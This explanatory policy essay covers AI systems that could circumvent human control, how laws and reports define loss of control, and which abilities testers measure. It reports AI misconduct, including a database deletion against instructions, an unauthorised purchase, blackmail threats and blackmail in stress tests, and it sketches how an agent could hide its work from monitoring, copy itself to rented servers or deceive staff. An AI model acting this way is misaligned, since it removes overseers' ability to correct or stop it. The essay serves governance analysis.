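# AI systems that could circumvent human control, and how governments can prepare for them

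## What does it mean for an AI system to circumvent human control?

An AI system circumvents human control when it prevents the people responsible for it from directing, monitoring, correcting or stopping it. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a short paper by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues published in *Science* in May 2024, asked governments to prepare for systems that could do this. Most of its 25 authors are computer scientists at universities in North America, Europe, Israel and China, but they also include the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The paper argued that companies had begun to build AI that pursues goals and acts in the world, while existing governance initiatives "barely address autonomous systems". Many of those initiatives were voluntary, and they tended to leave out military systems and systems still in development.

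For frontier AI in general the paper proposes measures familiar from other dangerous industries, such as legal liability and outside audits. For "exceptionally capable future AI systems" it goes further, and the one example it gives of such systems is autonomous systems that could circumvent human control. Governments, the authors write, must be prepared to:

- license the development of these systems;
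- limit how far they may act on their own in important social functions;
- stop developers from building or deploying them when worrying capabilities appear;
- make controls on access to them compulsory;
- require information security that can withstand state-level hackers.

The measures would last until adequate protections are ready, and the authors want governments to build the capacity for them now.

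Because this advice concerns systems that "could" circumvent human control, a government that followed it would act on what a system is able to do, before the system had done it and perhaps before anyone knew whether it ever would. Whether that is sensible depends on distinctions that people often blur.

The systems that Bengio and colleagues have in mind run on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such a model's behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by programmers. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) explains that a language model usually starts its training by learning to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. This produces surprisingly broad abilities, from translation to writing software. Developers do not choose these abilities individually, and they often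 discover some of them only after release.

A language model by itself produces text. It becomes an AI agent when someone connects it to tools, such as a web browser or an email account, and lets it carry out a task in many steps without a person approving each one. Turning a model into an agent takes little work. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was not an autonomous system, but people quickly adapted it to browse the web, design and run chemistry experiments, and operate other software, including other AI models. An agent's mistake can cause harm before anyone has a chance to check what it did.

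### Capability, propensity and opportunity

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to merge duplicate entries in its customer records. The office manager notices that the agent is merging different people who share a surname, and she types an instruction to stop. Ordinarily, the agent stops and someone repairs the records. For the agent to circumvent her control instead, it must be able to defeat the instruction, tend to do so, and have the access it needs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026), a scientific review originally commissioned by some thirty governments, calls these factors sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity and an enabling deployment environment.

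*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written at the testing organisation Apollo Research, defines capability as the behaviour a system can perform under ideal conditions, with ample resources and skilled prompting. An agent that merely ignores an office manager's message gains a few minutes, because she can still close its account, ring the IT department or restore last night's backup. To resist all of these measures, the agent would need a good deal of capability. It would have to conceal what it was doing, plan over many steps and cope with people actively trying to regain control.

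Propensity is how likely the agent is to use such abilities in given circumstances. Most bookkeepers know enough to embezzle but never do, and an agent might likewise be able to hide its work but never do so. An agent can also have a harmful propensity without the ability to act on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and expose him. Nobody had intended such output, so it counts as a bad propensity of some sort, but making a threat in a chat takes far less ability than carrying it out. Using these terms does not assume that the agent has an inner life. "Deception", for instance, here means behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others.

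Opportunity covers the tools, access and permissions an agent has where it works. Stix and colleagues distinguish between technical means and authorisation. An agent without the means to send email cannot contact anyone that way, however well it writes, and an agent that can open a website may still lack authorisation to post there. If the company gave its agent only a copy of the customer records, even a malicious agent could do no more than damage that copy. If the company also let it open cloud accounts and manage passwords, the agent could allocate itself more computing power or widen its own privileges.

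An agent can circumvent the manager's control only if it has the necessary skill, a tendency to resist her, and access to the systems it would need. If an unskilled agent tries to resist, it will make mistakes and somebody will notice. A highly capable agent with broad network access but no tendency to resist will stop when she tells it to. A capable agent that does tend to resist still can't act against her without access.

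These factors affect one another. A sufficiently capable agent might persuade the manager to grant it more permissions, or find its own way to get them. The company also has an ongoing incentive to grant them, because a more capable agent is worth more when it has more access. Stix and colleagues advise governments and companies to concentrate on opportunity for now, because researchers don't agree on which capabilities would be enough to circumvent control, or at what level. Opportunity is the factor an office can most easily control today, but Stix and colleagues expect economic pressure to erode limits on it.

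Others start from capability. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) offers a rule of thumb that a model should be treated as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its goals turn out wrong. A decent argument for this rule is that a model has the same capabilities wherever it is deployed, whereas its opportunities change with every new customer and its propensity to cause harm is very hard to establish across all the situations it may meet. The drawback is that the rule also covers models that would never have misbehaved. Bengio and colleagues accept a similar drawback when they ask for a power to halt development "in response to worrying capabilities".

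Recent papers keep this basic division but disagree on details. *SysAdmin* (2026), which measures power-seeking in frontier models, requires both strong capabilities and the propensity to use them, and does not count a single unsanctioned act in a laboratory as loss of control. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) borrows from criminology the idea that harm occurs when motivation, ability and weak supervision coincide, but it replaces weak supervision with the model's own ability to keep going despite monitoring and intervention. This treats a feature of the workplace as a feature of the model, which makes the employer's decisions about access harder to see. The older division seems more useful to governments, because they can regulate employers as well as developers.

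### Misuse, malfunction and handover

A clerk at the same company tells the agent to copy the customer list and send it to a competitor, and the agent does so. This is misuse. A person controls the agent throughout, but that person either should not have control or is using it for a bad purpose. The company can dismiss the clerk and close his account, and the agent does nothing to prevent this.

Misuse can turn into circumvention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers people who might deliberately build or instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe humans should have less of it. Some users who have grown attached to AI systems may want to free them from restrictions on ethical grounds. In such cases a person sets the system going, but afterwards nobody else can stop it, and perhaps that person can't either. Whether control has been circumvented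 depends on what happens when the people responsible for the system try to stop it, not on who started it.

Malfunction is different again. For example, the manager's message might never arrive, or the agent might take "stop merging the Smiths" to mean that it should move on to the Joneses. She tries again and the agent stops. Stix and colleagues discuss two real cases of roughly similar severity. In one, an AI system deleted an entire database although its instructions forbade it to change the code. In the other, OpenAI's agent Operator bought something for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option, even though OpenAI had trained it to ask for consent before irreversible steps. They classify both as "deviation", meaning harm that is limited and easy to contain, and don't consider either one loss of control. None of the concrete loss-of-control scenarios they found in the literature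 involves such minor harm, and a term that covered every such lapse would soon be useless for setting priorities.

Stix and colleagues' classification seems right as far as it goes, but it sorts events by the size of the damage, not by whether the system worked against anyone. An agent that hid its activity from the office manager for an hour and did fifty dollars' worth of harm would count as a deviation, just as a deleted database does, but it would be much more informative. Stix and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse. They also point out that a malfunction, with no wayward goal behind it, could cause a serious loss of control if the system had enough access, so circumvention is only one of several ways to lose control of an AI system.

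People could also lose control of AI systems without a struggle. As Bengio and colleagues put it, AI systems "will not need to plot for influence if it is freely handed over". They argue that once autonomous systems work faster and more cheaply than people, a company that pays humans to verify every decision will lose ground to one that does not, and that governments and armed forces face the same pressure. Each may cut back on checking because its rivals have. Critical functions could then end up with machines that people no longer seriously supervise, even if nobody wants that result.

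In the office, a clerk might at first review every merged record. The agent does well, so the clerk starts reviewing only one in a hundred, and a year later the company gives him other work. The stop button still works, but no one is left who would notice when to press it, and if someone did, no one would know how to do the job by hand.

The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the upper house of the UK Parliament, calls this passive loss of control. In active loss of control, a system undermines its overseers. The Library lists two further causes of the passive kind besides competition: decisions that are too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to follow, and "automation bias", the habit of trusting automated decisions too much. Passive loss of control requires no propensity to resist and no unusual capability, so testing the agent for dangerous abilities would not reveal a problem.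 Of the powers that Bengio and colleagues list, restricting AI systems' autonomy in key societal roles applies to it most directly.

The passive route also makes the active one easier, since every check a company drops is one fewer obstacle for a system that does resist. This is partly why *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) objects to treating loss of control as a yes-or-no event that one safeguard could prevent. The paper recommends putting more effort into preserving human control over whatever people depend on, so that they can absorb a partial failure, reset and rebuild. For the company, that would mean keeping the backup and somebody who understands the records. This advice is sensible, but it helps less against a system that can interfere with the recovery.

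### Goals that nobody intended

Propensity is usually the hardest part of the idea to believe, because it isn't obvious why a system that a well-meaning company built to tidy records would work against the person in charge of it. The usual explanation is misalignment, a tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what developers, users or society intend. Misalignment can arise by accident, and researchers describe two main ways this happens.

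One problem is that the training signal captures the developer's goal imperfectly. In much of modern training, the model attempts a task, some procedure scores the attempt, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is a proxy for what the developer wants, so undesired behaviour can also score well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. The evaluators meant to reward correct answers but were rewarding answers that seemed correct to them. Researchers call this problem goal misspecification.

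The other mechanism, goal misgeneralisation, can occur even when the score is right. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, always placing the coin in the same location during training. When they later moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The agent could still get through the game as skilfully as before, but it used that skill to pursue a goal its makers had not intended. Throughout training, getting the coin and going to that location had earned the same score, so nothing in the process could favour one over the other. Training never covers every situation, and the difference appeared only in one that it had not covered.

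Both mechanisms could affect the records agent. Suppose its developer scored it on completed jobs and people almost never interrupted it during training. Then "finish the job" and "do what the manager wants" would have earned nearly identical scores. The two goals first conflict on the day the manager types "stop". If the agent learned something closer to "finish the job", her instruction is an obstacle to that goal, just as a locked file would be.

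Bengio and colleagues further argue that a system pursuing almost any goal may adopt strategies that serve as means to it. Avoiding human intervention is useful for many goals, because a system that someone has switched off can't complete them. Money, influential allies and spare copies of itself are also useful for many goals. The argument assumes that the system is capable enough to find and carry out such strategies, but not that it hates people or has a built-in survival instinct.

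The coin agent shows that a system can stay competent while learning the wrong goal. It does not show that the system would resist correction, since nobody was trying to stop it. A 2025 study by Aengus Lynch and others, described by the House of Lords Library, is somewhat more relevant. In a fictional corporate setting, models with harmless business goals blackmailed officials, leaked sensitive information and disobeyed commands. But the study was a stress test designed to provoke failure, so it does not measure how often such behaviour would occur in a real office. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit flaws in the feedback they receive, but finds too little evidence to say whether today's tendencies would grow into a danger of losing control.

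Experts disagree sharply about the risk. Some consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In October 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review of the experimental literature, rated the plausibility of loss of control as weak on present evidence. It attributed this rating to the immaturity of the tests and explicitly declined to conclude that the risk is low. The mechanisms are still well-founded reasons to expect AI systems to have somewhat wrong goals, but how often such goals would lead to resistance to human control remains an open empirical question.

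### How the idea entered policy

The worry that AI systems could circumvent human control is about as old as computing. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and the statistician I. J. Good all raised it. In 2023, researchers began to turn it into something companies could test for and governments could regulate.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which appeared in May of that year, had 21 authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, several universities and a number of research institutes. Shevlane and colleagues proposed that developers check each new model for dangerous capabilities and, separately, for the propensity to use them harmfully. Their table of nine capabilities did not list "circumventing human control", but it included abilities that would contribute to it, notably situational awareness (a model's knowledge that it is a model, and of whether it is being tested) and self-proliferation,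 which includes breaking out of the environment where the model runs. They covered only misuse and misalignment. They left incompetent performance to existing kinds of test, and set aside risks that arise mainly from how AI interacts with wider social and economic forces, arguing that testing a model reveals little about them. This excluded voluntary handover, which Bengio, one of the 21, helped to bring back in the *Science* paper a year later.

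Two months later, Anderljung and colleagues addressed regulators directly. They defined frontier models as highly capable models that could possess capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Their four examples of such capabilities were developing biological and chemical weapons, producing disinformation, carrying out cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception and obfuscation. The paper discussed licensing as a possible response, but acknowledged that its definition of frontier models was too imprecise for a law.

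Governments took up the subject that November at Bletchley Park in England, at a meeting the UK Government called the first of its kind in its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union acknowledged that substantial risks might come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They resolved to study the risks together and to develop policies suited to their own circumstances. The declaration does not define control or commit any government to acquiring particular powers over developers. Six months later, the *Science* paper listed such powers.

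In his annual threat update in October 2025, Sir Ken McCallum, the Director General of MI5, raised the possibility of autonomous AI systems that evade human oversight and control. He added that he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios, and that AI might never "mean" anyone harm. Lord Fairfax of Cameron then tabled a question for debate in the House of Lords on 8 January 2026, asking what the government was doing about this possibility.

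## How do laws, scientific reports and companies define it?

Laws and scientific reports disagree about what counts as circumventing human control, or as the loss of control that may follow from it. In the earlier example, a records agent hid its activity from the office manager for an hour and did fifty dollars' worth of damage. Suppose she had ordered it to shut down, and it kept its work out of her monitoring log until she noticed and closed its account. Under one bill introduced in the US Congress in 2026, that hour could be grounds for a federal order against the developer, while California law would probably not even require the developer to report it.

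### The texts

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, treated evasion of control as one sign of a "dual-use foundation model". The term covers large general-purpose models that perform very well, or that someone could easily modify to do so, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health (Federal Register, 2023). One of the order's three examples is "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Anderljung and colleagues had used almost the same words three months earlier. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

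The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025; GPAI means general-purpose AI) defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It is one of four "systemic risks" that signatories must assess. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. The code also lists possible sources of systemic risk, dividing them into capabilities, propensities and opportunities much as researchers do. The capabilities include evading human oversight, the propensities include harmful resistance to goal modification, and the opportunities, which the code calls affordances, include access to tools and computing power.

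California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law, available in full as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), relies on two terms. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things at the time, and one of them is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". A "critical safety incident" has already happened. The law recognises four kinds:

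- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

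SB 53 never defines "loss of control", although one of these incidents depends on it.

New York's RAISE Act now resembles California's law. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster's comparison, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, finds the same definition of catastrophic risk in both states. The act's list of incidents, as given in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), also follows California's.

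Two federal bills focus on what a system does. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It would create a compulsory testing programme at the Department of Energy to estimate how likely a system is to cause various incidents, including a "loss-of-control scenario". LegisLetter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*, shows no action after the bill's referral to a Senate committee on the day the senators introduced it.

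Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026. A draft dated ten days earlier lists four kinds of "covered incident". One is a loss-of-control scenario, in which an AI system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The others are interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down; a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or costs at least $100 million.

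Scientific reports usually define loss of control as a situation, since they don't need to set a condition that triggers legal duties. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, as quoted by Stix and colleagues, describes AI systems that come to operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues for the research institute RAND, describes situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

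| Text | Object of the definition | Must the loss be irrecoverable? | Level of harm | Events inside tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register) | A model's ability | No | A serious risk, with no figure; no harm need occur | Count as evidence of the ability |
| EU code (European Commission) | A risk that people lose an ability | No, though difficulty of reversal adds weight | Significant impact on the EU market, with no figure | Count as evidence of the risk |
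| SB 53 (AGORA), catastrophic risk; same in New York | The risk of an event | No | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Count as evidence of the risk |
| SB 53, critical safety incident | An event | No | Death or injury for loss of control; increased catastrophic risk for deception | Count, except deception in a test designed to elicit it |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, loss-of-control scenario | Behaviour | No | None, except in a final catch-all | Count |
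| AI Kill Switch Act, covered incident | An event, mostly described as behaviour | No | Ten deaths or $100 million for one form of incident; none for the others | Do not count |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 edition | A state of affairs | Yes, or close to it | None stated | Not addressed |
| RAND (Somani and colleagues) | A situation | No | Potentially catastrophic consequences | Not addressed |

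The agent's hidden hour meets some of these definitions but not others. It is a loss-of-control scenario under several parts of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's definition, and it is a covered incident under the AI Kill Switch Act because the agent concealed its actions from a monitoring mechanism. California's deception clause does not apply, because the agent deceived the office manager, who is a user, and did not interfere with its developer's monitoring. Under the International AI Safety Report's definition, the hour was not a loss of control, because the office manager had a clear path to regaining control and took it.

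### Ability, behaviour or event

A definition based on events applies only after something has happened. If a frontier model escaped its developer's control but had not yet harmed anyone, California's clause on loss of control would not apply. The deception clause requires no injury, but it protects only the developer. It would not cover a model that deceived many customers but left the developer's own controls intact. This seems a real gap, because agents do much of their work in customers' systems.

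SB 53's other term, "catastrophic risk", partly makes up for this because it concerns the future, and large developers must assess it before anything has gone wrong. But the definition covers evading control only if it could lead to a very large loss of life or property. A developer that believed its model could escape but would not then cause harm on that scale could conclude that there was no catastrophic risk.

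Before the amendment, New York's law defined a "safety incident" more broadly. It could include a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, provided that the event suggested that the model could cause or had caused critical harm. An agent that began copying files without being asked might have qualified before it hurt anybody. The amended law is more predictable for companies, but the state would now receive fewer reports of incidents that might serve as warnings.

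Definitions based on behaviour can catch such cases early, but they also cover many others. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill lists seven criteria for a loss-of-control scenario, and meeting any one is enough. For example, an AI system may break a rule set by its designers or operators, work beyond the scope they intended, or behave "contrary to its instruction or programming". An agent that misreads a date and emails the wrong customer meets at least one of these criteria. An agent that refuses a clerk's request to send the customer list to a competitor may also meet one, because it disobeys an operator, even though its designers would want it to refuse.

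Only the seventh alternative, which covers systems that "otherwise" behave unpredictably, mentions harm to humanity. A court might take "otherwise" to mean that the first six must also involve harm to humanity, but that isn't the natural reading, and it would be an odd way to draft a harm requirement.

The definition's breadth is less of a problem here because the bill uses it to decide what the Department of Energy should measure. A testing programme can record thousands of small acts of disobedience and later find out which ones predict something serious. A definition needs to be more precise when meeting it has more drastic consequences. This one would be unworkable as the trigger for an emergency shutdown order, because ordinary software faults would meet it every day.

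The AI Kill Switch Act attaches drastic consequences to a loss-of-control scenario and defines it more narrowly. The system must pursue an unintended goal, for instance by obtaining its own weights without authorisation or by disobeying instructions where critical infrastructure is at stake. This excludes simple mistakes, at least in principle. But investigators can observe only what a system did and must infer its goal. In the coin experiment, the people who trained the agent could not tell what it was pursuing until they moved the coin. An official who had only hours to decide whether an agent had an unintended goal or had misunderstood its instructions would have a harder task.

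The bill's other clauses partly avoid this problem. Under one of them, interference with a shutdown instruction counts whatever the goal behind it, even if the AI system isn't the one interfering. An engineer disabling the shutdown mechanism to protect a product launch would seem to count too.

Executive Order 14110's definition, by contrast, could apply to a model before any incident or misbehaviour. It required only evidence that the model had the dangerous ability or could easily be modified to acquire it. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from exploiting that ability. Of these definitions, this is the closest to what Bengio and colleagues recommend, because a government could act on it before any harm occurred.

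The drawback is that applying this definition depends on tests, and in 2023 no agreed test existed. The order therefore directed the Secretary of Commerce to work out technical conditions. In the meantime, reporting duties would apply to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. A developer can count these operations and can usually predict the total before training starts. But the count doesn't measure whether a model can deceive its overseers, and a smaller model might be better at this than a larger one.

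SB 53 and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill use the same figure of 10²⁶ to decide which models they cover, so the figure has lasted longer than the order. Under a newer White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency instead decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Officials can adapt their judgement faster than legislators can change a number in a statute, but outsiders will find the decision harder to predict or check.

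The Hawley-Blumenthal bill includes circumventing human control in its definition of artificial superintelligence. Under that definition, the system might be able to rewrite or upgrade itself without help, in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight". It must also operate autonomously for long periods and match or exceed human performance across most domains, so a specialised agent that excelled only at escaping control would not qualify.

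### Recovery, harm and tests

Reserving "loss of control" for cases with no clear way to regain control limits the term to grave situations, but officials may not know whether a way exists until they have tried several and failed. If an agent has copied itself onto servers in three countries, its developer might find every copy within days or might never find them all. A legal power that depended on whether control could be regained would be hardest to use while officials were still finding out, which is when it could do the most good.

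Other industries have not settled the matter either. Stix and colleagues found that "loss of control" in aviation can mean an aircraft departing from its intended flightpath, and in road safety a car turning away from the path its driver intended. Pilots and drivers often recover. In the nuclear industry, the phrase can refer to a runaway chain reaction such as Chernobyl, but also to losing licensed radioactive material. The European Commission's code has a sensible compromise, which treats difficulty of reversal as one of several features that make a systemic risk more serious, but does not require that the risk be irreversible.

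Definitions also differ over whose control matters. If a thief steals a model and runs it on his own computers, and it follows his instructions, the developer has lost control but the thief has it. The case therefore doesn't meet the International AI Safety Report's definition, which refers to systems outside "anyone's control". SB 53 refers to control by the model's developer or user. The EU code covers theft as a security matter and, unusually, lists AI models as possible "insider threats" alongside disgruntled employees, so a model that copied out its own weights would be in the same category as an employee who stole them.

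None of these texts directly addresses control that people hand over voluntarily. The EU code could cover the clerk who stopped checking the agent's work, because he and his colleagues have gradually lost the ability to direct it reliably. RAND's phrase about inadequate oversight could cover him too. But the causes that the code lists under loss of control, such as deception, self-replication and power-seeking, all concern the model, so a developer working through the list might never consider a case like the clerk's.

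A minimum level of harm makes a definition easier to apply, since people can count deaths and estimate costs, and it excludes trivial faults. Legislators have chosen very different minimums. California's property damage threshold for a catastrophe is ten times the AI Kill Switch Act's economic damage threshold for a covered incident. But any minimum excludes cases in which an agent evades its overseers and is caught before it does damage, and these are the sort of events from which a government could learn with the least harm. The EU code uses the term "near miss" for something similar, a situation in which a serious incident could have occurred but did not. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill goes further and counts an attempt at any of its listed incidents as an incident.

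Whether a definition covers behaviour during tests is just as important. Much of the evidence that AI systems might resist control comes from laboratory experiments, and developers would have less reason to look for such behaviour if finding it exposed them to an emergency order. The AI Kill Switch Act therefore excludes anything that occurs during "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately trying to expose a system's flaws. This protects honest testers, but it may also exclude accidents in which a system breaks out of a test and affects other people. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* noted that an escape of this kind, which OpenAI disclosed that same week, would not appear to trigger the bill's emergency power.

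A lawyer could argue the opposite, because the bill defines red-teaming as something that happens in a controlled environment, and a system that has left that environment is arguably no longer taking part. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so the point would be open to dispute at a time when a dispute could be harmful. SB 53 handles this better because it exempts only deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". If a model deceived its developer during a test of its programming skill, the exemption would not apply. Congress could narrow the exclusion in the AI Kill Switch Act in a similar way, or limit it to events whose effects stay inside the test.

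### Three degrees of loss of control

Stix and colleagues started with the loss of control scenarios that researchers describe in detail. They searched 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies for passages that explained how an AI system could bring about some outcome. Forty scenarios fitted at least one of four published definitions, including those of the EU code and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. Only 12 were specific enough for the team to estimate what the outcome would cost. Four of these ended in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The others involved a war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

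The authors then placed the 12 scenarios on a graph with two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing further harm and to interrupt the harm it has already set in motion. For both, they used estimated economic cost as a stand-in, and converted it to a score:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

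An event costing one dollar scores 0, and one costing $550 trillion scores 100. The scale is logarithmic, so multiplying the cost by ten always adds about seven points.

The graph has three regions. **Deviation** covers minor lapses, such as the deleted database. **Bounded loss of control** covers great damage that people can eventually contain, though perhaps with great difficulty or loss. **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. Eight of the scenarios fell into the bounded region and the other four into the strict one. In one bounded scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. The AI resists removal, but people take the affected systems offline and slowly recover.

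The line between deviation and bounded loss of control lies at about $1.4 billion, or 62 points. This is the $1 billion threshold that a 2011 US government assessment of national risks used for cyberattacks on data, adjusted for inflation. The same assessment used $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios cost about $30 billion, more than twenty times the $1.4 billion threshold, so putting the line at $100 million or $10 billion would not have moved any scenario across it. The line is a reasonable administrative choice, but the scenarios do not establish it. It also doesn't match the laws well, since an incident with $1.1 billion in property damage could be a catastrophe under California law but a deviation on the graph.

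Stix and colleagues call economic cost an imperfect measure, and they suspect that extinction is over-represented because it is easy to price. They don't regard any of the boundaries in their taxonomy as exact, and a separate summary of their work describes it as "approximate rather than numerically sharp". They also left out the gradual disempowerment of humanity because its outcome is too uncertain for their method.

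The most important limitation is that the paper uses the same cost estimate for both severity and persistence, because the scenarios rarely include much detail about persistence. The paper argues that the two are nearly equivalent in these cases, but using one estimate puts every scenario on a diagonal line, so the graph in effect measures one thing. Suppose a copy of a model is running on rented servers that nobody can find, and so far it has done nothing harmful. Its persistence is high and its severity is close to zero. The paper's definitions can describe this situation, but its cost-based scores would put it in the bottom corner with the trivial faults, even though a government would surely want to know about it.

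The scenarios researchers write down are also an imperfect guide to what "loss of control" means. People who write about the future dangers of AI are unlikely to describe an agent that did fifty dollars' worth of damage. The absence of such scenarios is good evidence of what worries researchers, but weaker evidence that small cases belong to a different category. The three degrees are most useful for matching legal duties and emergency responses to the scale of an event, as Stix and colleagues recommend.

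### The thresholds that companies set

None of these texts specifies how good a model must be at evading control before it becomes dangerous. Lawmakers leave much of that decision to developers. SB 53 requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework describing the capability thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk. The framework must also cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". New York's law requires identical frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster. Companies that sign the EU code also define their own tiers of systemic risk.

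The companies have written about control in fairly general terms. Stix and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's 2025 safety policy commits it to assessing abilities that could help a system "undermine human control". They also report that OpenAI has discussed loss of control among the societal impacts in its system cards, which describe a model's testing and risks. Neither phrase sets a threshold that a tester could use to decide whether a model had passed or failed.

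Other parts of the same laws set figures for training compute, revenue, deaths and property damage. When California's Department of Technology reviews the definition of a frontier model each year, it must consider whether outsiders can verify who falls under the law, and whether developers can work this out before training begins. The law contains no similar test for the thresholds of ability that developers choose. For human attackers, the EU code defines a standard non-state threat as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals working for several months with up to €1 million, but it has no similar measure for a model that tries to evade its overseers.

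The European Commission's code lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model if the developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise, the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and no known difference between the two suggests a material increase in risk. This comparison is at least partly measurable, and it spares developers from repeating work on models that have barely changed. But it is of little use for models that are clearly more capable than their predecessors, which matter most for control.

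Somani and colleagues found in July 2025 that companies' safety frameworks differed on how to escalate a risk, and that there was no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommended that governments and developers agree on a shared definition and on criteria for detecting such incidents. Without these, two companies could test equally capable models under their own published rules and reach opposite conclusions about whether the models threatened human control.

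## Which abilities would a system need, and how are they tested?

No single test can establish whether an AI system could circumvent human control, so testers measure the separate abilities it would need. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven, including planning and self-replication. A similar list appears in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. That list adds the ability to carry out cyberattacks, do AI research, and earn or seize money and computing power.

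### What resisting control would take

If the records agent kept merging customer records after the office manager told it to stop, she could call the IT department that day and the developer the next. To continue despite them, the agent would have to keep working for days, notice when a plan had failed and find another. An agent that loses track of its work after twenty minutes isn't much of a threat when people have a week to stop it.

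Computer intrusion matters because most controls over an agent are computer systems. The company uses software to control what the agent may open, record what it does and close its account. An agent skilled at intrusion might get past that software and give itself access that nobody had granted, or tamper with the monitoring. What it could do would then depend on how well the company had secured its network as well as on what the company had allowed.

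Closing the account stops an agent that runs only there. If the agent has already started a copy on a rented server, somebody has to find that copy too. To make a working copy, the agent would need the model's weights, a computer powerful enough to run them and a way to keep paying for it. The weights would be the hardest of these for an office agent to get, since they normally sit on the developer's servers. Agents that work inside AI companies have much more access to those servers.

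People are also part of the controls. An agent might persuade the manager that the merging was correct, or the IT department that someone had closed its account by mistake. Doing this well takes some ability to infer what people believe. Deception can also defeat monitoring, because nobody tries to stop an agent whose work looks normal.

Situational awareness makes all of this easier. An agent can't deliberately keep its work out of the monitoring log if it has no information about the log. Situational awareness can also help a model recognise that it is being tested, which makes test results harder to trust.

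Customers pay for most of these abilities. Companies want agents that can work for a week without help, and security teams want agents that find a network's vulnerabilities before criminals do. Developers therefore can't simply remove the dangerous abilities, because most of them are also useful.

### From a scenario to a decision

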